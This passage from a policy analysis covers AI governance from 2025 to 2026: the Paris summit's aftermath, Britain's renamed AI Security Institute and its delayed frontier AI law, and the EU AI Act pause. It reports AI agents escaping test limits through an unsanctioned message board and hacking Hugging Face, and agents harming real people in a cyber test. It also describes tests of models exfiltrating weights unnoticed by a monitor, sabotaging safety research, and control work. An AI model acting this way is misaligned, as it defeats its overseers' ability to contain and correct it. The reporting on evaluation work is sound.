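The EU's headline figure of €200 billion is the sum of the last two rows. The French total may overlap with the private European one, so adding all three could count some projects twice.

Macron described the whole €109 billion as private, but a TechCrunch tally, cited in *Macron Announces $112B AI Investment*, included €10 billion from Bpifrance, the French state investment bank. The largest pledge, of up to €50 billion, came from the United Arab Emirates, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield promised another €20 billion. The pledges Stargardter listed for Reuters included more than €1.2 billion that Amazon had already promised in May 2024. Companies have followed through reasonably well so far. By mid-2026, 11 of the 13 that had announced French data centres at the summit or at an investment event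 that spring had secured at least one site.

The centrepiece of InvestAI was a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where European companies could train very large models. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the first public money would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, so the Commission was, at least at first, redirecting money the EU had already budgeted.

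Progress on the gigafactories has been slow. The Commission opened the call for tenders only in July 2026, by then for at least seven sites. It offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoped for €20 billion more from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). In November the organisers moved the deadline for part of the call to February 2027, two years after the Paris announcement, because national governments needed more time to complete their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

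### How critics and supporters judged the summit

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made the most direct criticism. According to Computer Weekly, she said the statement did not build on the safety commitments of the earlier summits and offered no way to hold companies accountable for harm. The objection is serious because each summit was supposed to prepare the next. If governments drop unfinished work whenever the host changes, companies have little reason to take promises made at a summit seriously. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected more to the speeches. She called it misleading to say that regulation stifles innovation, and asked who benefits when an opaque system can fire someone without an explanation.

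American business groups welcomed the change. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech "a much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits devoted to safety. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary regulation, which requires developers to address possible harms before anyone has shown that they will occur. Their case is strongest where the harm is speculative and the benefit is near, as with a diagnostic tool that a hospital could use today. It is weaker for the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

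Others liked the new agenda for reasons unrelated to deregulation. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI wrote in *Expert Comment* that the summit had missed an opportunity for global governance, but they welcomed the statement's shift away from the earlier framing. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, cared more about the institutions founded in Paris than about the communiqué. He pointed to a coalition on sustainable AI and to Current AI, a foundation to fund public-interest AI. Marcus also saw promise in both, provided the foundation got enough support and stayed independent.

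### What governments had decided before the summit

The speeches were so striking that it is tempting to date the turn from them. But several of the decisions came earlier:

- In September 2024 Draghi published his report, and in December the Commission announced the first seven "AI factories", smaller forerunners of the gigafactories.
- On 6 January 2025 Canada's AI bill lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session.
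- In mid-January Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which presented AI as a source of growth.
- On 23 January President Trump signed an order on AI, and his administration began reviewing the safety measures that agencies had taken under Joe Biden.
- In late January the Commission published its Competitiveness Compass, an economic programme that drew on Draghi.
- On 6 February all EU member states approved the Paris statement, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), so they had accepted its thin treatment of safety before Vance spoke.

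Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* looks for domestic causes of Britain's change and doubts the "convenient narrative" that it was a gesture to Washington. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after the speech, and the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive that same week, but both decisions were probably also in preparation beforehand.

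The summit is therefore unlikely to have caused the turn. American influence remains possible, because governments had known since November 2024 that Trump would return to office and could have adjusted in advance. Some governments had also not yet turned when the summit opened. South Korea promulgated its AI Basic Act in January, and the EU AI Act's first prohibitions began to apply on 2 February, eight days before the summit. The summit did make it easier for ministers to say openly that they wanted to put growth first, because they would be joining the United States, France and the EU.

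### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, again leaving "safety" out of the title. Modi's government organised it around "people, planet and progress", which kept the broad Paris agenda and added development. Bengio's group again published its safety report shortly before the leaders met. The measures in the closing declaration were voluntary, as in Paris, but this time the United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration, along with China.

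## Britain's institute moves from safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, technology secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It kept its initials, AISI, and Kyle promised that its work "won't change". His department issued a press release that day, and ten days later he explained the new name again in a letter and a written statement to Parliament. His explanations differ on how much was changing and whether AISI would still study AI systems that escape human control.

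### How the government explained the new name

The press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new criminal misuse team at AISI, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as making child sexual abuse images with AI. AISI would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

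The government also narrowed AISI's work, saying it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" so that it could concentrate on the most serious risks. Ministers presented the changes partly as growth policy, arguing that a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up adoption. In the same release, they announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the developers whose models AISI tests, to explore using its Claude assistant in public services.

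Every danger the government listed that day involved someone deliberately causing harm by building a weapon, attacking a computer network, committing fraud or abusing a child. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a report for Fortune, Meyer (2025) concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the possibility of AI "running amok".

Kyle corrected that impression on 24 February in his letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) cited the warning in Yoshua Bengio's safety report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that Britain must not ignore such risks. He also told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. Work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department, through the Fairness Innovation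 Challenge and AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

Kyle was less consistent about how much he was changing. In the letter he wrote that the change brought AISI "into line with public expectations", which implies that the institute had been out of line with them. In the written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start.

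The AI Safety Institute's remit was broader than most of its early testing. The results it published in May 2024 covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents and the strength of safeguards. But in the UK government's November 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers had told it to explore "all the risks", including bias and misinformation. In early 2024 the institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its "societal impacts work". One of its two early case studies concerned bias, according to We Count's catalogue entry *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*. Meyer adds that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks, including bias in AI used by transport and emergency services. The government later dropped bias, which had been a small part of the institute's work.

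### What counts as safety and what counts as security

AI security, which is about attack, crime and weapons, is a narrower aim than AI safety. Four cases show where the two overlap.

| Case | AI safety | AI security | In AISI's remit after February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model escapes its operators, with no attacker involved | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
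| A hiring tool unfairly rejects women | Yes, in the broad sense | No | No |
| Someone uses AI to make child sexual abuse images | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ministers said they were choosing the most serious risks, but in practice they also chose risks that involved an offender. The hiring tool and the abuse images show this most clearly. Both harm individuals rather than the state, and neither requires a frontier model, but the abuse images involve a criminal, while the company using the hiring tool may not know the tool is biased.

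Applied strictly, that test would also exclude the escaped model, because nobody intends the harm. An escape could still be considered a security problem, since the damage could resemble that of an attack and the same cyber defenders would have to respond. But the remedies differ. A government can try to deny an attacker access to a model, or strengthen the safeguards that make the model refuse. Neither helps much if the model itself is working around its operators. Researchers then need to know what the model tends to do when it has the chance, and whether human oversight would catch it. An institute that studied only attackers would have no reason to do that research, so AISI's subsequent work matters more than the word ministers chose.

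### What AISI has worked on since

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute published its priorities in *Our Research Agenda*. It named six areas of risk, none of them about bias or discrimination: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that can serve both medicine and weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

Much of the institute's agenda concerns harm with no attacker. The autonomous systems team studies loss of control by identifying the abilities a model would need for it and building a test for each. One set of 50 tasks measures whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model must copy out a model's weights while completing a legitimate job, without another AI system noticing. A separate control team assumes that a model may have harmful aims and tests whether monitoring and restrictions would still contain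 it.

The alignment team works on preventing AI systems from having harmful aims, starting with methods to ensure that very capable systems are honest. In a post about the agenda, the AI Security Institute said the team studies systems that pursue a harmful course on their own and "are not under human control". Officials at the Bletchley summit used "loss of control" in the same sense.

The new criminal misuse team began with a simpler test. AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money without alerting auditors, and reworded them to make a large set. They gave the requests to several models and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that the tests covered only single written requests and measured whether a model would comply rather than how much it would help a real criminal.

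AISI's publications up to October 2026 follow the agenda fairly closely. According to its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, it examined three Anthropic models for misalignment in November 2025. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 alignment projects, and contributions from new partners brought the fund to £27 million. In April it reported on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It also published work on abuse images, fraud and cybercrime.

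Some of AISI's work is hard to fit within a narrow definition of security. The institute studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, and how much they raise office workers' productivity. Misinformation was in its 2023 remit, and "freedom of speech" was probably the government's new term for that subject. If so, AISI published a study on misinformation in September, after ministers had renounced the topic in February. Meyer's report that the institute had stopped watching societal risks was therefore wrong, although it was a fair reading of the press release.

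AISI also encountered loss of control in its security work. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026), it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. In response, it paused its riskiest cyber tests and strengthened its security before resuming most testing around the start of October.

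By then AISI's access to new models was in doubt. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports on 25 September that both companies would keep new models from AISI. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. AISI still needed the companies' consent to see a model before release, as it had under its old name. On the same day it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

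Narayan's announcement also shows how much the meaning of "security" had broadened. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government included loss of control among the risks from which hospitals and utilities need protection, and began planning for serious incidents involving AI agents. Twenty months earlier, it had not mentioned loss of control in the press release on AISI's new name.

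Kyle's promise that the work would not change was mostly accurate, with work on discrimination the clear exception. AISI expanded its research on loss of control, added work on crime, and continued to study AI's effects on society.

### Everyday harms and defence work

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to that exception. He told Fortune that bias, discrimination and privacy were well-established harms that the government had promised to tackle through AISI, and that it was unclear whether any plan to do so remained. Many more people will apply for a job or a loan at a company that uses AI than will encounter a terrorist with a pathogen.

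Kyle's letter gave the government's answer, which was that other teams in his department would handle bias. This makes some sense, since AISI's expertise is in frontier models and a bank's credit-scoring system may not involve one. But the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people who develop remedies for bias, and AI assurance concerns how organisations adopt AI. As Kyle described them, neither involves government scientists testing the leading models for bias, which AISI's original remit allowed. His letter therefore doesn't show that anyone would take over this testing, although other work on bias would continue.

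Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the change. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that such models are vulnerable to cyberattack and that an adversary might extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that AISI would examine military systems superficially and give false assurance that they were safe. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

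Kyle's letter, sent ten days after the announcement, partly answers her fear about military systems. He described the joint work with the defence laboratory as assessing what advanced AI can do in science with both civilian and military uses. This is research into a threat, not approval of a weapon. None of the six areas in the research agenda is the certification of military systems. But AISI also says that it cannot publish all its methods and objectives, and the agenda omits details of its dual-use science, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

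Khlaaf's point about industry is the stronger one. AISI needs the goodwill of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to see their models early, and the government announced its deal with Anthropic in the same press release as the institute's new name. Another government unit negotiated that deal, which gives AISI some separation from it. But AISI is part of a ministry, and ministers who want a company's help with growth have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

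### The American institute and the international network

The American institute changed its name less than four months after the British one. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security, whereas British ministers had never disowned their institute's past in this way.

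Both institutes' tasks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the department's examples don't include loss of control. It also gave CAISI duties that AISI doesn't have, such as assessing the state of international AI competition and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This gave Britain's closest partner in testing an official duty to resist some of the laws that allied governments were drafting.

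In July, Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Evidence supports both readings. The centre kept testing models, and in July 2026 it and AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But in March, NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, put spreading AI through the US economy first in its list of focus areas, which also included promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China.

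The United States renamed its center again in the autumn of 2026, this time changing almost nothing else. President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the new label as part of an effort to improve the technology's image. By 12 October AISI was calling its partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

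The international network dropped "safety" as well. When it first met in San Francisco in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government said the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became coordinator of the network, which the United States had first chaired.

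The network's ten members remained the same, and Australia, Canada and Singapore still had AI safety institutes when it met in Seoul in July 2026. By then the network had completed its first guidance document, written for outside organisations that test AI models. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. This guidance concerns how to measure risks, whereas ministers in Seoul two years earlier had planned to set thresholds for severe risks.

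## Britain's promised law on frontier AI

AISI has never had the power to make a developer hand over a model for testing. Labour won the July 2024 election promising a law on frontier models that could have given AISI that power, but by early December 2026 ministers had not introduced a bill. Their reasons for waiting have changed several times. Most recently, they have argued that a country that regulates foreign AI developers on its own may lose access to their models.

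### A narrow promise and a broad growth plan

Labour's promised law could have been short. It would have covered only a handful of frontier developers, and in November 2024 technology secretary Peter Kyle planned to make their voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which it had commissioned from Matt Clifford, a technology investor. The government promised to act on all 50 of his recommendations, most of which concern the supply and use of AI. Clifford wanted twenty times more public computing power by 2030, "growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission faster, and much wider use of AI in public services. He wanted regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI innovation, and he suggested that a central body might one day license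 experimental products even where a sector's own rules would block them. He also recommended continued support for AISI but did not recommend binding duties for frontier developers.

The plan did not cancel the promised law, so companies had to prepare both for a law and for none. In a January 2026 debate, one peer complained that ministers expected companies to get ready for "potentially heavy-handed measures" while leaving them "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is a competitiveness argument for deciding either way, because a company can budget more easily for a known rule, or for no rule, than for a bill that keeps being delayed.

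### Why the bill kept slipping

Ministers originally planned to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that they had delayed it until at least the summer to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that also covered AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and it would have to wait for the next session of Parliament.

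The June explanation is hard to reconcile with the original promise. Copyright was the subject of a bitter dispute between AI companies and British musicians, writers and publishers, and it had little to do with testing frontier models. By joining the two issues, ministers made a law on a handful of developers wait for a copyright settlement that was not expected soon.

Over the following months ministers talked less about the bill and more about growth. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, began the substance of his reply by discussing Britain's future prosperity and a new package of reforms and investment, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025). A government witness gave a parliamentary committee a more principled reason for caution, saying that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the direction AI was taking.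 The witness preferred to build up expertise in AISI, regulate quickly where something was going wrong, and adapt rules through schemes such as the AI Growth Lab, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament.

That is a good objection to writing technical thresholds into a statute, because a threshold set in 2024 would have been out of date by 2026. It is a weaker objection to the law Kyle described, because Parliament could give AISI a right to test models and let the institute decide how.

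A new session of Parliament opened in 2026. In a Lords debate that June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker said that the United States feared falling behind China while Britain "fears impeding growth" and pointed to Europe as a warning. The speaker noted that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity across the economy but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety. In September, Heaton (2026) wrote in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* that no bill had yet appeared.

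### Pressure for a law in the autumn of 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what companies had to report after such an incident and whether the government still thought their voluntary commitments were enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). At about the same time, peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Kelly, 2026).

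Ten days after Onwurah's letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, said in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the government had concentrated on the growth benefits of AI, although it credited the government with reducing some risks, especially to national security. The committee went much further than Onwurah, calling for a dedicated AI law and, as Heaton explains, a single independent regulator, with heavier duties for riskier uses. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. Such a law would resemble the EU's AI Act more than Labour's frontier bill, and Parliament could pass either the law or the bill without the other.

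By then Andy Burnham was prime minister and had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit to any of them.

Narayan set out the government's position more fully at Imperial College London on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in nineteenth-century mills, but that these achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He argued from this that expert institutions matter more than new statutes. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but added that the government would not look to law alone. The comparison supports the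 case for legislation at least as well, because the mill inspectors had a law to enforce and AISI's experts do not.

The measures he gave Parliament the same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), were mostly about defence:

- Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 government departments, and the government would extend this work.
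- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- The government would explore how British hardware expertise could help to verify companies' claims about how they develop and run their systems.
- Ministers would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that it dealt better with AI-enabled attacks and loss of control.

A taskforce under Patrick Vallance, reporting to Burnham, would lead the wider work. Vallance had defended voluntary testing as science minister in 2024. Narayan said in the Cabinet Office announcement that developers should not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but no British law required them to comply. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, a report on the speech, Woollacott (2026) asked whether the pledges went far enough.

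### Whom the cyber amendment reaches

The government tabled its amendment to the cyber bill on 19 October. Press accounts of it differed widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to understand how cyber incidents involving AI occur and to stop them from happening again. Smith (2026) describes it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. On her reading, the government could inspect a company, test its systems, require it to test its own models, and penalise it if it refused.

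These accounts are compatible because one describes the amendment's purpose and the other its reach. The bill updates 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as energy, health care and drinking water, to protect their computer systems. It also covers some of their suppliers, which it calls critical suppliers. Smith argues that if a power company or data centre uses an AI model, the law could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it is based.

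| Developer's situation | Could the amendment reach it? |
|---|---|
| It sells a model to a hospital or power company | Yes, as a critical supplier |
| An essential service builds a tool on its open-weight model | Yes, according to Smith |
| Only consumers and unregulated businesses use its model | Not by this route |
| It has trained a model but released it to nobody | Not by this route |

The power therefore applies only where an essential service is involved. Most of the leading developers probably meet that condition, because companies sell frontier models to almost every industry, including regulated sectors. The more important gap, in the last row, is testing before release. Kyle's bill would have made it compulsory, but a model that nobody outside its developer has used is not yet a supplier's product. An amendment based on supply would therefore give Britain power over a company's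 existing products but would not guarantee that it could examine the next one before release.

Developers also have no new duties yet. The government plans to consult industry and set the detail in secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers from an Act and which Parliament usually examines less closely. Smith objected that ministers had introduced such a broad clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, about a week before what she expected to be the only real debate. MPs had at least one more opportunity to debate it, because the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Her complaint about timing is still fair, because ministers had gone more than two years without introducing a bill that Parliament could have examined at every stage.

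### "Guardrails for growth"

Byrne's committee had begun its own inquiry on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and government officials. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs.

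The result, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), came out on 18 November. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. AISI has no legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Companies face too few controls on how they train, contain and use models internally before release.
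5. They need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Most of these gaps result from the way AISI works. The committee praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access or disclosure of incidents, and that companies are not obliged to act when AISI judges a model less safe than they do. The cyber amendment could narrow some of the gaps, chiefly the one in incident reporting, and on Smith's reading it might also help with independent testing. The fourth gap would remain because it concerns models that developers have not yet supplied to anyone.

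The first gap may be the hardest to close because experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. But a right of access to models doesn't depend on resolving these disagreements, and test results might help to resolve them.

The committee's main political argument, stated in its report's title, is that safety law serves growth. Like Vallance in 2024, members linked AI adoption to trust, and they added that AI agents breaking out of test environments had damaged that trust. To show what was at stake, they cited OECD estimates that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4–1.3 percentage points. The committee calculated that this could mean up to £38 billion of extra output a year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

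Both sums use the top of the range. An extra 1.3% a year compounds to about 13.8% over a decade, which on current output of roughly £2.9 trillion comes to £400 billion. The bottom of the range gives about £120 billion. More importantly, the figures estimate what AI might be worth to Britain, not what a safety law would add. An opponent of the law could cite the same £400 billion as what Britain would risk losing by driving developers away. The figures show that adoption matters a great deal, which both sides accept, but not whether regulation would speed it up or slow it down.

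The committee also argued that Britain already has strong expertise in assurance, the business of testing AI systems and checking claims about them, and could sell this service abroad. Mandatory testing would give British assurance firms customers at home, much as compulsory audits do for accountants. The gain would be smaller than £400 billion, but the link between mandatory testing and growth is much easier to see.

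### Testing before release

Burnham took up part of the committee's case on 30 November, when he told MPs he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI". Byrne, who questioned him, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The prime minister read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

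Burnham offered four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. For independent verification, outside experts, perhaps working inside the companies, would check whether developers were managing their risks. He said some people in the industry, worried by the pace of development, had told the government that intervention was needed. He presented the principles as the start of an international discussion ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, not as the outline of a bill.

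Five days later Blaise Metreweli, chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), asked AI companies for pre-release testing of their models. "Released models cannot be recalled," she told the Doha Forum (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). This applies most strongly to open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back copies already downloaded. It is partly true of closed models too, because a developer can switch off a model but cannot undo an attack already carried out with it. Metreweli also wanted governments to act together (CBS News, 2026, *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*), but she did not call for a British statute.

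Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out a new law the next day. Speaking on the BBC on 6 December, he rejected compulsory outside testing before release and said Britain relied on each sector's regulators for oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). He acknowledged the public demand for action, but said that if a legal step made Britain lose access to frontier models, "that would be counterproductive" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

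Reynolds did not strictly contradict the prime minister, since Burnham had never said that verification should be compulsory or that Britain should require it alone. But it is hard to see how independent experts could check a company that declines to give them access.

### The access argument, premise by premise

Reynolds's case has four premises, the last two of which he left partly unspoken:

1. American companies build the most capable models, and Chinese companies follow after a time lag.
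2. Britain needs those models.
3. If Britain alone imposes a safety law, developers will withhold their models or delay them.
4. Britain would lose more from this than it gained in safety.

The first premise is true, and Reynolds concluded from it that AI safety was not something "any one country could pass a law for". Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) both describe his warning as one about unilateral rules. But the premise was just as true in July 2024, when Labour made its promise, so it cannot by itself explain why ministers changed their minds.

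Dependence on the models has grown since then, which strengthens the second premise. The government's own pilots used frontier AI to find flaws in public systems. Smith adds that in October 2026 someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts believe runs about 70% of websites. Attackers will use the newest models to look for such flaws, so a defender who gets the same model three months later has a serious problem. This is Reynolds's best argument, because it makes access to the models a matter of safety.

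The third premise is a prediction about how companies behave, and some evidence can test it. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She attributes the British delays to regulatory friction, but a frontier AI law cannot have caused them, because Britain did not have one. The EU has the AI Act, stricter rules for large platforms and active privacy regulators, yet its rate was only four percentage points higher than Britain's. These averages may hide the most important delays, since losing the best model for half a year could do more harm than losing ten minor ones.

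Disputes over other national and European rules show what companies do when they object strongly.

| Product and place | Rule at issue | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A privacy regulator's order | OpenAI blocked Italian users, then returned after about four weeks with new privacy controls |
| Threads in the EU, 2023 | Digital Markets Act | Meta launched it about five months after the US and UK |
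| Apple Intelligence on EU iPhones, 2024–25 | Digital Markets Act | Apple released it about five months after the US |
| News on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, from 2023 | A law requiring payment to publishers | Meta blocked news, and the block was still in place two years later |
| Apple's strongest cloud encryption in Britain, 2025 | A reported secret order to give the government access | Apple withdrew the feature |

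The British case shows that a company will use the threat of withdrawal against a market of Britain's size. But the lasting withdrawals came when a government wanted something the company thought would ruin the product, such as open-ended payments or weaker encryption. When a company found compliance tolerable, customers waited weeks or months for the product. None of these rules required a safety test before release, so they are only analogies. Such a test seems closer to the demands companies tolerated, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all let AISI test models before release without a law requiring it.

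The government has not acted as if the third premise were true in general. In his October speech Narayan boasted that it had banned the use of AI to make intimate images without consent, announced a social media ban for children under 16, and stood up to "the richest man in the world" and won. All of these meant imposing British rules on foreign technology companies. If Smith reads the cyber amendment correctly, ministers were also seeking power to inspect foreign AI developers less than two months before Reynolds warned against Britain regulating them alone.

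Goodwill has not guaranteed access either. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to be planning to keep new models from AISI, although Britain had no testing law for them to object to. Narayan told Parliament that retaining the institute's access had taken weeks of work with the companies and the American government, including talks at a gathering that the King hosted in Scotland. Reynolds could answer that this shows how easily a clumsy law might upset the arrangement. But he was mainly worried that British customers would lose a product, while the September reports were about British scientists losing early access to new models. A law could secure that early access while putting some sales at risk, and ministers have to weigh the two separately.

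Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the law would do. If Britain banned a dangerous closed model from its market, an attacker abroad could still use it against a British hospital, but the hospital's defenders would no longer have it. A unilateral power to stop a release would therefore give Britain little protection and could have serious drawbacks. A right to test models, by contrast, could let AISI learn what a model can do before criminals get it, so that hospitals and utilities could prepare even if the release went ahead on the planned day. Reynolds's argument is strong against the committee's proposed power to halt deployment but much weaker against a legal right of access for AISI, which is close to what Labour promised in 2024.

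## The campaign to pause the EU's AI Act and what was enacted

The EU had already passed the AI Act, so delaying it required a new law, whereas British ministers could delay their promised law by not introducing a bill. The European Commission had to propose the new EU law, and the European Parliament and the member states had to approve it. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties on high-risk AI systems were due. It postponed those duties by 12 or 16 months, left the rules for the most capable models in place and banned two more kinds of AI system.

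### Pausing, simplifying and repealing

Pausing a duty delays when companies must meet it, simplifying it reduces the paperwork or the number of companies covered, and repealing it removes it entirely. People on both sides of the debate often treated these as the same thing. Many companies wanted a pause so that the EU could simplify the rules before they applied, while many critics saw a pause as the first step towards repeal.

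A job applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejects would go without the Act's protection temporarily under a pause and permanently under repeal. A simpler form for the software company to fill in may not affect her at all.

### How the Act sorts systems and models

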